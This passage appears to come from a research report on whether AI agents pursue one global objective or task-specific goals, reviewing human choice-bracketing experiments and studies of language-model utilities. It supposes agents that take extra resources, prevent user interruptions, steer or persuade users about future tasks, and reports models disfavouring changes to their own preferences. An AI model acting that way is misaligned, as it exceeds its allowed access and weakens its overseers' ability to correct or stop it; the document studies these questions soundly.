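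The extra resources might be a rented server or somebody else's computing time. Part of the remaining 1% chance of failure might come from the user interrupting the work, so the agent could also improve its odds by preventing interruptions. A goal that expires at midnight therefore gives no assurance about how the agent will behave before then. It may even make the agent more wasteful. If using up Tuesday's whole computing allowance would raise Monday's score from 8 to 8.1, the Monday-only assistant will use it, even if that leaves nothing for Tuesday's task. The two-day maximiser wouldn't, because its expected total would fall from 13.5 points to 8.1.

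The bound does limit how much a plan can add. Starting from 0.99, the most is 0.01, however many resources the plan uses. If every plan that used many resources carried a penalty larger than that, the agent would never choose one. No fixed penalty would have this effect for a goal without an upper limit, such as the chess robot's.

One alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. If the assistant accepts any plan with at least a 0.98 chance of success, both plans qualify, so the rule permits the plain one but doesn't require it. If there are nine resource-hungry plans for every plain one, and the assistant picks among them at random, it will use extra resources nine times out of ten. Raising the threshold to 0.995 makes things worse, because only the second plan qualifies. The rule also permits the assistant to hand the task to a maximiser,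 which is likely to clear almost any threshold.

A more careful version picks at random from the best tenth of the plans that people would ordinarily try. If one such plan in a million is disastrous, the assistant's chance of picking a disastrous one is at most 1 in 100,000, because keeping only a tenth of the plans makes each remaining plan at most ten times as likely to be picked. That risk may be acceptable for a single task, but over 100,000 independent tasks the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63%. The assistant also can't find a plan much better than anything people would try, which is often the reason for using a capable system.

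Penalties on resource use address the problem more directly. Suppose the plain plan uses 1 unit of resources, the second plan uses 4, and the assistant loses λ points for each unit. The second plan loses 3λ more points, so the assistant prefers the plain plan once λ is above 0.003. If λ is above 0.99, the penalty outweighs the benefit of even the plain plan, and the assistant does nothing. The designer therefore has a wide range of values to choose from. But suppose success at another task is worth 1,000 times as much. The second plan then adds 9 points, so λ has to exceed 3 to rule it out, and with a penalty that high the assistant won't do ordinary tasks at all. No single λ works for both tasks, so the penalty would have to grow with the importance of the task.

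The designer must also decide which resources the penalty covers. If it covers only computing time, the assistant has a reason to use up its user's time or someone else's free service instead. Covering more resources removes this incentive but can widen the goal beyond the task. For example, an assistant penalized for all the electricity used in the building has a reason to switch off other people's machines. The penalty should cover only what the assistant itself uses or causes others to use, which can be hard to measure.

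### Telling the models apart

Since an agent of either kind may grab resources or resist interruption during a task, such behaviour isn't good evidence of a global objective. Obedience isn't good evidence against one either. Thorstad describes asking his dog to drop something unpleasant it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it, but given that he has asked, it would rather drop it. An AI system with one fixed objective might likewise change course when told to, because it cares about what people want or because it takes the instruction as a sign that something is wrong. For example, if carrying on is worth 10 points when all is well and −100 when it isn't, and stopping is worth 0, the system should stop once it thinks the chance of trouble is above 1 in 11.

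The best evidence of whether an agent's goal is global or task-specific is whether it will sacrifice something in the present task for the sake of a later one. Even this doesn't clearly classify the neutral assistant, which will give up a point on Monday to write notes for Tuesday but not to influence what Tuesday's task is. In the table below, it matches the global model in the first row and the task-specific model in the last.

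| Point of comparison | One global objective covering all tasks | Goals that apply only within a task | Does it tell the models apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs between tasks | Gives up points on one task to gain more on another, at a consistent rate | Has no rate of exchange, so its choices across tasks may not fit any single rate | Yes, over repeated choices in which the agent divides its own effort |
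| When a task ends | Goes on pursuing the objective and keeps whatever is useful for it | Has no further reason to act or to stay in operation | Yes |
| New instructions | Follows them if the objective favours doing so, and otherwise may resist | Takes up the new goal between tasks, but may resist in the middle of one | Only if the agent resists after the old task is over; obedience fits both |
| Acquiring resources | Acquires them for present and future tasks | Acquires them if they help with the present task | Not during a task; yes if the agent pays to keep them afterwards |
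| Steering future tasks | Steers whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost | Steers only if this helps with the present task | Yes, if steering lowers the agent's score on the present task |

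## How people choose across separate decisions

Most people will give up something today for the sake of a later task, so at least some of their goals extend beyond what they are doing now. People are also the capable agents that researchers have studied longest. If competence pushes an agent towards a single global objective, people should weigh their separate decisions together. Psychologists and economists have tested this since about 1980, mostly with gambles for money, and have found that people often make each choice without considering how it combines with their other choices. Researchers call this narrow bracketing, as opposed to broad bracketing, which takes the combined result into account.

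Within a single kind of task, people come fairly close to maximising a utility function. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at varying prices. Only 20 of them made choices that some utility function fits perfectly, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly. Most of the departures were modest, though. Dembo and colleagues scored each person by how far the person's budgets would have to shrink before the inconsistencies disappeared, so a score of 0.9 means that the person in effect wasted up to a tenth of the money. For expected utility, 29% of people scored above 0.9, compared with 68% for a broader class of utility functions that also allows people to dislike unknown odds. But all of these choices belonged to one kind of task, so the study doesn't show how people choose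 across tasks.

### The paired gambles

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at once and to read both before answering either.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| First | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
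| Second | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Altogether, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 people a choice between these two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

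Each half of the popular answer looks reasonable by itself. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. To see how this produces A and D, suppose someone values a gain of x dollars at √x and a loss of x dollars at −√x. Then A is worth 15.5 and B only 0.25 × √1,000, or 7.9, while C is worth −27.4 and D is worth −23.7. This person picks A and D. But if they apply the same function to the totals, A and D together are worth −16.8 and B and C are worth −16.6, so the ranking reverses. (B and D would come first, at −15.8.)

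So the mistake doesn't require two utility functions. Someone with a separate goal for each decision would have no reason to care about the total, yet everyone chose the better total once Tversky and Kahneman had added the options together. The respondents seem to have applied a single goal, ending up with more money, to one decision at a time. They isolated a small problem, as Savage thought everyone must, but they didn't derive the values they used in it from the larger problem. Jones, by contrast, considers what a convertible would add to the rest of his life.

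### Who can be led into a dominated choice

One combination of gambles dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount of money, and a better chance of reaching at least one amount. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that almost anyone who brackets narrowly, making each decision without considering the others, will choose a dominated combination if offered the right pair of decisions. The proof relies on the risk premium, a gamble's average payoff minus the certain amount that the person finds equally good.

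For example, suppose a woman finds an even chance of $0 or $100 as good as a certain $40. The gamble's average is $50, so her risk premium is $10. If both prizes are $1,000 larger, she finds the gamble as good as a certain $1,048, so her premium is $2. Offered the small gamble or $41, she takes the $41. Offered the large gamble or $1,047, she takes the gamble. She now has $1,041 plus an even chance of another $100. The opposite choices would have given her $1,047 plus the same chance, so she has given up $6 for nothing. With different certain amounts, the loss could be almost $8, the difference between her two premiums.

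We can construct a pair of decisions that harms someone who considers each one separately whenever adding a fixed sum to all the prizes changes that person's risk premium. Only people with constant absolute risk aversion, whose premium never changes this way, are safe from narrow bracketing, because they would make the same choices if they considered everything together. Economists widely agree that constant absolute risk aversion isn't the best description of real people. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that, under expected utility, someone who gives even slight weight to each decision's separate result can be harmed in the same way. Their theorem proves that a harmful pair exists, but it doesn't show how often people face one.

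They also repeated the original experiment in London, with pounds instead of dollars and the amounts divided by 100. Some participants gained or lost real money on top of a £22 fee for attending, while others made hypothetical choices.

| Version | Participants | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real money, small amounts | 53 | 28% | 11% |
| Hypothetical, small amounts | 44 | 34% | 9% |
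| Hypothetical, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% | 8% |
| Real money, small amounts, totals shown | 45 | 0% | 38% |

Fewer people made the dominated choice than in 1981, and again no one made it when shown the totals. Seeing the totals also made a large difference in a representative sample of Americans surveyed with the original dollar amounts, where 66% chose A and D when they saw two decisions and 6% did when they saw the totals. But for another pair of gambles, 29% chose the dominated option even when shown the totals. Narrow bracketing can't explain this, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for it.

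An estimate from the survey is that people made about 89% of the decisions with narrow brackets. This estimate depends on the assumption that everyone has the same utility function, which is certainly false. A cruder calculation avoids the assumption by comparing people who faced the same gambles in two different groupings. Even if broad bracketers can have any preferences, as long as they like more money, they could account for at most a third of the choices.

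### Shopping at two stores

A person who chooses A and D isn't bracketing broadly, but they may be choosing carelessly rather than treating each decision as a separate problem. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) tested this by presenting the same decision several times, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside another. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way every time, while a broad bracketer may choose differently because the other decision changes which combined outcomes are available.

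In one of their experiments, participants bought imaginary apples and oranges at two stores, and Ellis and Freeman told them exactly how their purchases would turn into money:

payment = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

The formula rewards having some of each fruit, and it applies to the total from both stores. In one round, participants had 8 tokens for a store where an apple cost 2 and an orange cost 1, and 24 tokens for a store where both cost 2. Someone who treats each store as a separate problem buys 1 apple and 6 oranges at the first and 6 of each at the second. The total of 7 apples and 12 oranges pays $14.93. But apples are relatively expensive at the first store, so it is better to buy 8 oranges and no apples there, then 10 apples and 2 oranges at the second. That gives 10 of each and pays $16.

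In this experiment, the formula set how much an orange was worth compared with an apple, so participants didn't have to decide. In the other two, participants made that kind of judgement themselves when they invested in risky assets or divided money between two strangers. In the published version, Ellis and Freeman (2024), between 40% and 43% of participants in each experiment were consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with broad bracketing. The rest fitted neither pattern exactly. When Ellis and Freeman assigned people to the closest model, allowing for how easily each model could fit by chance, they classed 74% as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as something in between.

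Because so few people fell in between, Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing is a shortcut rather than a preference. People may not realise that combining the decisions would pay more, or may want to keep the problem simple. Their results support the same reading as the paired gambles, because the shoppers had a single written objective in front of them and most pursued it one store at a time.

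Brackets can also follow categories. The economist Richard Thaler described consumers who keep mental budgets, weighing one restaurant meal against another but not against clothes. Such a consumer behaves much like the task-specific agent, with consistent trade-offs inside each category and no fixed rate between them. Yet all the money comes from one bank account, and a consumer who notices unspent money in the clothes budget may well move it to another budget. Brackets can also divide time. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters, people put less money into a risky asset when they decided and saw results every round than when they had to commit for three rounds at once.

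If people bracketed broadly, they would also consider their finances outside the laboratory. Suppose an experimenter offers $100 today or $110 in a year, and a participant who wants money now can borrow at 5%. The participant should take the $110 and borrow about $105 against it. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* describes an experiment that made this reasoning as easy as possible, with every payment an instant bank transfer. Participants still didn't behave as though they were comparing the experiment's interest rates with the market's.

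### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Mistakes in laboratory experiments cost people very little money, so economists have looked for the same habit in people's working lives. They studied New York taxi drivers, who could decide each day when to stop. A driver who cares about total earnings and total leisure should work longer on busy days. But in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues found that in two of their three sets of records, drivers tended to stop earlier on days when they earned more per hour. Camerer and colleagues concluded that drivers decide one day at a time, and stop once they reach a loose target for the day's income.

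A daily income target can reduce a driver's total earnings. Suppose a driver wants $200 a day and can make $40 an hour on Monday and $20 an hour on Tuesday. He works five hours on Monday and ten on Tuesday, and makes $400. If he had split the same fifteen hours evenly, he would have made $450. If he had worked ten hours on Monday and five on Tuesday, he would have made $500.

The labour economist Henry Farber disputed the finding. Enough recording errors in the trip sheets can produce the pattern even if drivers have no targets, because researchers calculate a driver's hourly wage by dividing the day's income by the hours worked. If a trip sheet records a ten-hour shift as eight hours, the day looks both shorter and better paid than it was. Camerer and colleagues had tried to correct for this by using other drivers' wages on the same day. In 2005 Farber examined a new set of trip sheets and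 found that drivers' decisions to stop depended mainly on how long they had been working, not on how much they had earned.

Henry Farber later obtained electronic records of every taxi trip in New York City from 2009 to 2013. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) reported that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they could have foreseen the increase. Drivers varied a great deal, but few worked much less when they could earn more. These findings are hard to dismiss because the data set is so large. However, later work still supports a modified version of the idea that drivers aim for a daily earnings target. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that recent earnings made drivers more likely to stop, while money earned earlier in the shift had less effect. They suggest that a driver's target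 adjusts during the day as earnings come in.

Farber's result is good evidence against fixed daily targets, but weaker evidence that drivers bracket broadly. A driver who thinks only about today, and keeps going as long as the next hour's fares are worth the tiredness, would also work longer on busy days. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether drivers stop early today because they expect tomorrow to be busy and want to be rested.

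### Gaps in people's preferences

Narrow bracketing concerns how people combine choices, but a task-specific agent also has preferential gaps between its tasks. Forcing people to choose tends to hide these gaps, so researchers have looked for ways to let participants decline to choose.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) studied choices involving prospects with unknown odds. About half of their participants showed a pattern that contradicts any model with both complete preferences and "certainty independence", the assumption that mixing two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one a person prefers. People's preferences may have gaps, or certainty independence may be wrong.

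Suppose someone can win a prize by naming the colour of the next ball drawn from a bag of red and black balls in unknown proportions. If they let a coin choose the colour, they might be unable to decide, or they might definitely prefer the coin because it gives them an even chance of winning whatever is in the bag. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to separate these explanations and found that about half of the participants fitted a model of incomplete preferences based on the work of the economist Truman Bewley. In Bewley's original model, a person considers several sets of odds possible and prefers one option to another only if it does better under all of them, much like the earlier rule for weights on translation and code. Cettolin and Riedl also ruled out some other explanations, including simple mistakes.

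Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, used participants' choices between gambles to estimate their preferences, and paid them according to the estimates instead of the choices. Participants could therefore leave two gambles unranked without forfeiting the payment that depended on that comparison. 39% of people expressed incomplete preferences, and the rate was about the same among people who were certain of their beliefs and in gambles with known odds. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that most of the incompleteness came from imprecise tastes. So uncertainty about the odds, which Cettolin and Riedl emphasise, can't be the whole explanation.

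People with incomplete preferences can still be consistent when they do choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency (2022)* compares participants who had to choose with others who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, rather than by making contradictory choices. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than ordinary utility maximisation did. This resembles the agent Thornley describes, whose preferences are orderly but incomplete.

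All of these gaps appeared between options with money prizes, even though money provided a common measure. People probably have at least as many gaps when comparing a career with a friendship. But someone who can't rank two careers may care about both for the rest of their life, so having a gap is different from having a goal that ends with its task.

### Experience and stakes

If agents lose their inconsistencies because these leave them worse off, people should make fewer of these mistakes with higher stakes and more practice. Higher stakes have not helped much so far. Rabin and Weizsäcker found no significant difference between real and hypothetical payment at small stakes, and multiplying the hypothetical amounts by 100 made the dominated choice more common. In three further pairs of gambles, also hypothetical, between 40% and 50% of the survey's respondents made dominated choices that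 gave up $50 or $75 instead of $10. Neither education nor mathematical skill made a significant difference.

However, this is a weak test of the exploitation argument, because the participants who played for real money made the choice only once, and choosing A and D cost them ten pence. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that a typical respondent could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair of decisions with larger payoffs. The experiment didn't test whether people would still bracket narrowly after losing that much several times.

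Experience seems to matter more. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment, although they received no new information. They may have been working out what they liked. The economist John List found a larger difference between professional dealers and other people. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), he gave visitors to a sports card show one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since he handed them out at random, about half should have wanted to swap. Nearly half of the dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did.

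The taxi records give the clearest sign of selection. Farber found that new drivers who responded less to good earning opportunities were more likely to leave the trade, and that those who stayed quickly learned to respond more. Both findings fit the prediction that costly habits disappear as people abandon them or drop out. Lower earnings were enough to cause these changes, without anyone exploiting the drivers. But the drivers improved at one recurring decision, and the dealers were already good at the kind of trade they made every day. Neither result shows that experience leads people to set a single exchange rate between their work and the rest of their lives. This is roughly what we should expect if, as argued earlier, the pressure towards consistency applies only to choices that an agent makes or plans together.

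### Adding up the totals for a machine

People bracket narrowly at least partly because combining decisions takes attention. Few people would work out the joint odds of two gambles in their heads, but a computer program can do it instantly. If limited attention is the main cause, more capable machines may bracket more broadly than people do. However, a machine's goals might also be less connected than a person's. Nearly everything people earn and spend affects the same bank account and the same future self, so their choices always add up to some larger total. An AI system that translates for one user and writes code for another may have no such total unless its training gives it one. We can't learn from human experiments which of these differences will matter more, because each participant's choices all affected the same future self.

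Their design is still useful because it can distinguish two agents that otherwise behave the same way. The assistant described earlier can try to persuade its user to set an easier task on Tuesday. If it simply does Monday's work on Monday, it might have a goal that covers only Monday, or it might care about both days but have failed to consider them together. Seeing the two-day totals, which favour persuading, should make no difference to an assistant with a Monday-only goal, but a narrow bracketer that cares about both days would start persuading its user, just as Tversky and Kahneman's respondents abandoned A and D once they saw the sums.

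## Whether language models' stated choices fit one utility function

Unlike the people in those experiments, a language model can't keep any winnings, so researchers mostly describe two outcomes, ask it which it prefers, and treat its answers as choices. If one set of utilities fitted its answers across a wide range of outcomes, that would be some evidence that it has a broad utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that such utilities exist and that they fit better as models become more capable.

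### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues gave the language model descriptions of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The researchers therefore usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the options and asked again. For each pair, this gave them the share of answers that favoured each outcome.

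To turn these shares into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

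where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1. The difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the better outcome leads by 0.71 standard deviations and the language model should choose it about 76% of the time. If both variances were 4, it would choose the better outcome only 64% of the time.

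Each outcome keeps the same mean and variance in every comparison, so some sets of choices cannot be fitted. For example, if a third outcome z has a variance of 1 and a mean 1 below that of y, the language model should choose y over z 76% of the time and x over z 92% of the time. If it usually chose z over x instead, while still usually choosing x over y and y over z, no set of means could fit all three results.

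### What *Utility Engineering* tested

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, which included becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid hitting the earth, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. These make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so a program concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. The main text gives the number of language models as 18 open ones, whose developers publish their inner workings, and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (An appendix lists 28 open ones.)

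Preference cycles became rarer as models grew, and occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The fitted utilities also became better at predicting answers that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fit. In larger models, a linear formula could recover much of the ranking from the model's internal activity. This suggests that the ranking wasn't just a product of the fitting procedure, but the activity could also represent how desirable people generally consider an outcome, rather than the model's own preferences.

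A model's ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't show how it ranks lotteries, so Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility separately. They added lotteries to the comparisons, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each lottery, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average error, meaning the difference between the two, was smaller in more capable models. This was also true for events whose probabilities the model had to work out itself. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their probabilities. For these events, the correlation between a model's error and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

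An agent could maximise expected utility perfectly and still fail this test. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, choices between lotteries determine how far apart two utilities are. This test instead infers the distance from how consistently the model picks one outcome over the other, and that consistency may follow a different scale.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting situation with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models fitted this pattern better, but the fit was poor when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

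The last of these tests was whether models use the fitted utilities when they answer freely. One question was which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time.

### Time and change in the stated preferences

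*Utility Engineering* also tests how much weight models give to the future and whether they would want their preferences to change. In the first experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of one month to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Mazeika and colleagues took such curves as a sign that models give considerable weight to the future.

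But hyperbolic discounting makes an agent change its mind as time passes. Suppose an agent values a sum due in n months by dividing it by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $955 to it. If both payments are delayed by a year, it prefers the $1,050, which is now worth $457 to it, while the $1,000 is worth $455. If it applies the same formula again once the year has passed, it will go back to preferring the $1,000. Such an agent doesn't have a fixed utility function over its future, even if its answers on any single day are consistent.

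In the second experiment, models ranked futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rank a future lower when the reversal was bigger. This matches Omohundro's prediction that agents will want to keep their utility functions, but only in the models' stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

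### Ties, gaps and the order of the options

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have such gaps, and they take the fact that larger models are more decisive as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming more complete. The difficult cases are those where a model isn't decisive. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it always chose the money, and at $1,000 it always chose the car.

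*Utility Engineering* argues that when GPT-4o has to choose between options it is indifferent to, it always answers "A", whichever option is listed first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favours "B". Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other answers better for a wide range of models. This is good evidence that order effects don't hide a strong preference, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and another option, it should take the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $3,500, it would have a gap. Raising the offer to $10,000 would be too large an improvement to distinguish the two.

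A Thurstonian model can also fit a gap quite well. In the earlier example, an agent prefers a corrected translation T+ to the uncorrected T, but has a gap between each of them and a piece of code C. Suppose it chooses T+ over T 95% of the time and splits evenly between C and each translation. No set of utilities fits this exactly, because C would need the same mean as both translations. But we can give T a mean of 0 and T+ a mean of 1, both with a variance of 0.185, and C a mean of 0.5 with a variance of 25. The formula then predicts the agent will choose C over T 54% of the time and C over T+ 46%. Twenty answers to each question would be too few to distinguish these figures from even splits.

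Because of the large variance, the model would also sometimes choose an asteroid impact over C, which the real agent would never do. The accuracy score wouldn't show this, because it depends only on which outcome the model chooses more often.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) let models answer "Indifferent" and asked each question again with the options reversed. They counted a model as violating completeness if it called the options incomparable or if its choice depended on their order. Mazeika and colleagues would count GPT-4o's answers about the car as indifference, but Tak and colleagues would count them as a violation. A low score on Tak and colleagues' test could reflect real gaps in a model's preferences or carelessness.

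### Changes of wording

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affect the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question and changed the labels of the options. They also put the questions after long extracts from software-engineering tasks. The utilities correlated strongly across the different versions.

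Utilities estimated from two versions of a question can be highly correlated across hundreds of outcomes even if the rankings of similar outcomes often change. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each version adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from the two versions will have a correlation of 0.92. But if two outcomes have true utilities 0.2 apart, the two versions will give opposite rankings 43% of the time. The correlation is high mainly because the versions give the same ranking for outcomes with very different utilities, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak.

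### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied closer comparisons within a single task. They asked twelve models that answer without reasoning first, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 4, to choose between two portfolios, A and B, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. A language model scores every possible next word before it answers, and the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of each, so Buchanan and Foster didn't need to ask the seven open models repeatedly.

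They used six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Give one of the permitted answers | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Avoid cycles | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
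| Keep the same odds when a third, clearly worse portfolio is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Buchanan and Foster call the first test completeness, but a model passes it just by answering "A" or "B", so the test can't detect preferential gaps. The scores for avoiding cycles can't be compared directly with the figure of less than 1% in *Utility Engineering*, because Buchanan and Foster scored only triples whose first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A model answering at random would fail half of those.

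The last row covers a property that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If adding the third portfolio changes the odds between the first two by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k). Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. A model that favoured one portfolio by 100 to 1 would still favour it by about 7 to 1 after such a change, so its ranking can stay the same even when its preference weakens considerably. Some of the difference between models probably comes from how strongly they respond to the portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to respond more strongly, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

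They also measured how often the seven open models chose by position, picking the same label after the portfolios had swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. These results support the view that position matters mostly when a model is close to indifferent. However, choices between more return and less risk are also the ones we most need a utility function to predict.

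To describe each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The second has the higher V if β is below 5/875, or 0.0057. The fitted functions therefore predict that Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.0033, will choose the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.0114, will choose the safer one.

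But that prediction for Ministral holds for only one wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster gave it the same numbers in a compact list, its β fell to 0.0043, which implies that it would choose the riskier portfolio. Gemma 4 was much steadier, with a β between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings they tried. So even if a model chooses consistently within one wording, its preferences may change with another.

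### Models that reason first

Tak and colleagues tested four axioms, comparing models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that don't. For completeness, they asked models to choose between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow. For transitivity, they used sets of three options, some of them moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, or staying silent with the same result. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps. A consistent model should switch only once. For independence, they checked whether a preference for $30 over $20 held when each prize came with the same chance of getting $10 instead.

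The models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often, across different model families and sizes. But the prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model can pass those tests by doing arithmetic for a goal it was given, so passing is little evidence about any goal of its own. Buchanan and Foster also had four models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the effect of position grew in all four. The two results may differ because Tak and colleagues tested models with a reasoning mode, while Buchanan and Foster instructed ordinary models to explain themselves.

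In other experiments, Tak and colleagues set no goal, and Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, behaved almost exactly as though it were maximising expected winnings. A model that does this prefers a 40% chance of a prize to a certain $20 once the prize is worth more than $50. The larger Qwen3-8B was risk-averse about portfolios, even when it explained its reasoning first. Because the models and instructions also differed, this is only a hint that a model's attitude to risk depends on the task.

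Qwen3-4B was less consistent about buying and selling. It named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, whereas people usually do the opposite. If it would sell a mug for $4 and pay $6 for one, a trader could buy the mug from it, sell it back, and make $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training the model to be helpful may have taught it to offer fair prices instead of looking after its own interests.

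When told to act as though it were afraid, the model almost never gambled, but such instructions only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms. This pattern resembles the behavior of an agent with task-specific goals, but an agent with the single fixed goal of doing what the user asks would produce it too.

### Ranking an outcome and wanting it

When a language model ranks described outcomes, its choice has no consequences for it, and its answer may reflect what the questioner seems to expect. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning that Qwen3-4B produced when they asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The reasoning included the point that an AI can't receive money, discussed what the user might be testing, and ended with the conclusion that the answer should be "Indifferent", but the model then answered "B", the $30.

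The museum question is the closest *Utility Engineering* comes to a reply, since it shows that the fitted utilities predict some answers outside the "A or B" format. But naming a painting is still only a stated choice. The paper's best-known result has a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked directly, and they take the calculated rate to be its real, hidden value. But the two ways of asking may instead produce two different preferences. To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether the calculated rate or the direct answer better predicts what the model does when it has a job to carry out.

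### Testing one trade-off in several tasks

Even if one utility function perfectly fit a model's stated choices among all 500 outcomes, that would not show whether the model uses the resulting ranking in its work. A translation system could rank every state of the world consistently and never use that ranking while translating. Mazeika and colleagues found that the ranking barely changed when they placed their questions after software-engineering material, but they didn't test whether the ranking affects the software a model writes.

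A better test of whether a model has a global objective would measure the same trade-off in several unrelated tasks. For example, an assistant could book flights and arrange boiler repairs for the same user, choosing among options that differ in price and in how much of the user's time they take. Nobody would tell it how much the user's time is worth. In each task, we would fit the function

V = −(a × price) − (b × hours)

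and calculate b/a, the price that the assistant puts on an hour. This ratio doesn't depend on how strongly or erratically the assistant chooses, because that affects a and b equally. We would also need to repeat each task in several wordings, since Ministral's β shows how much the wording alone can matter. The tasks would count as different only if their rates differed by more than the rates for different wordings of one task.

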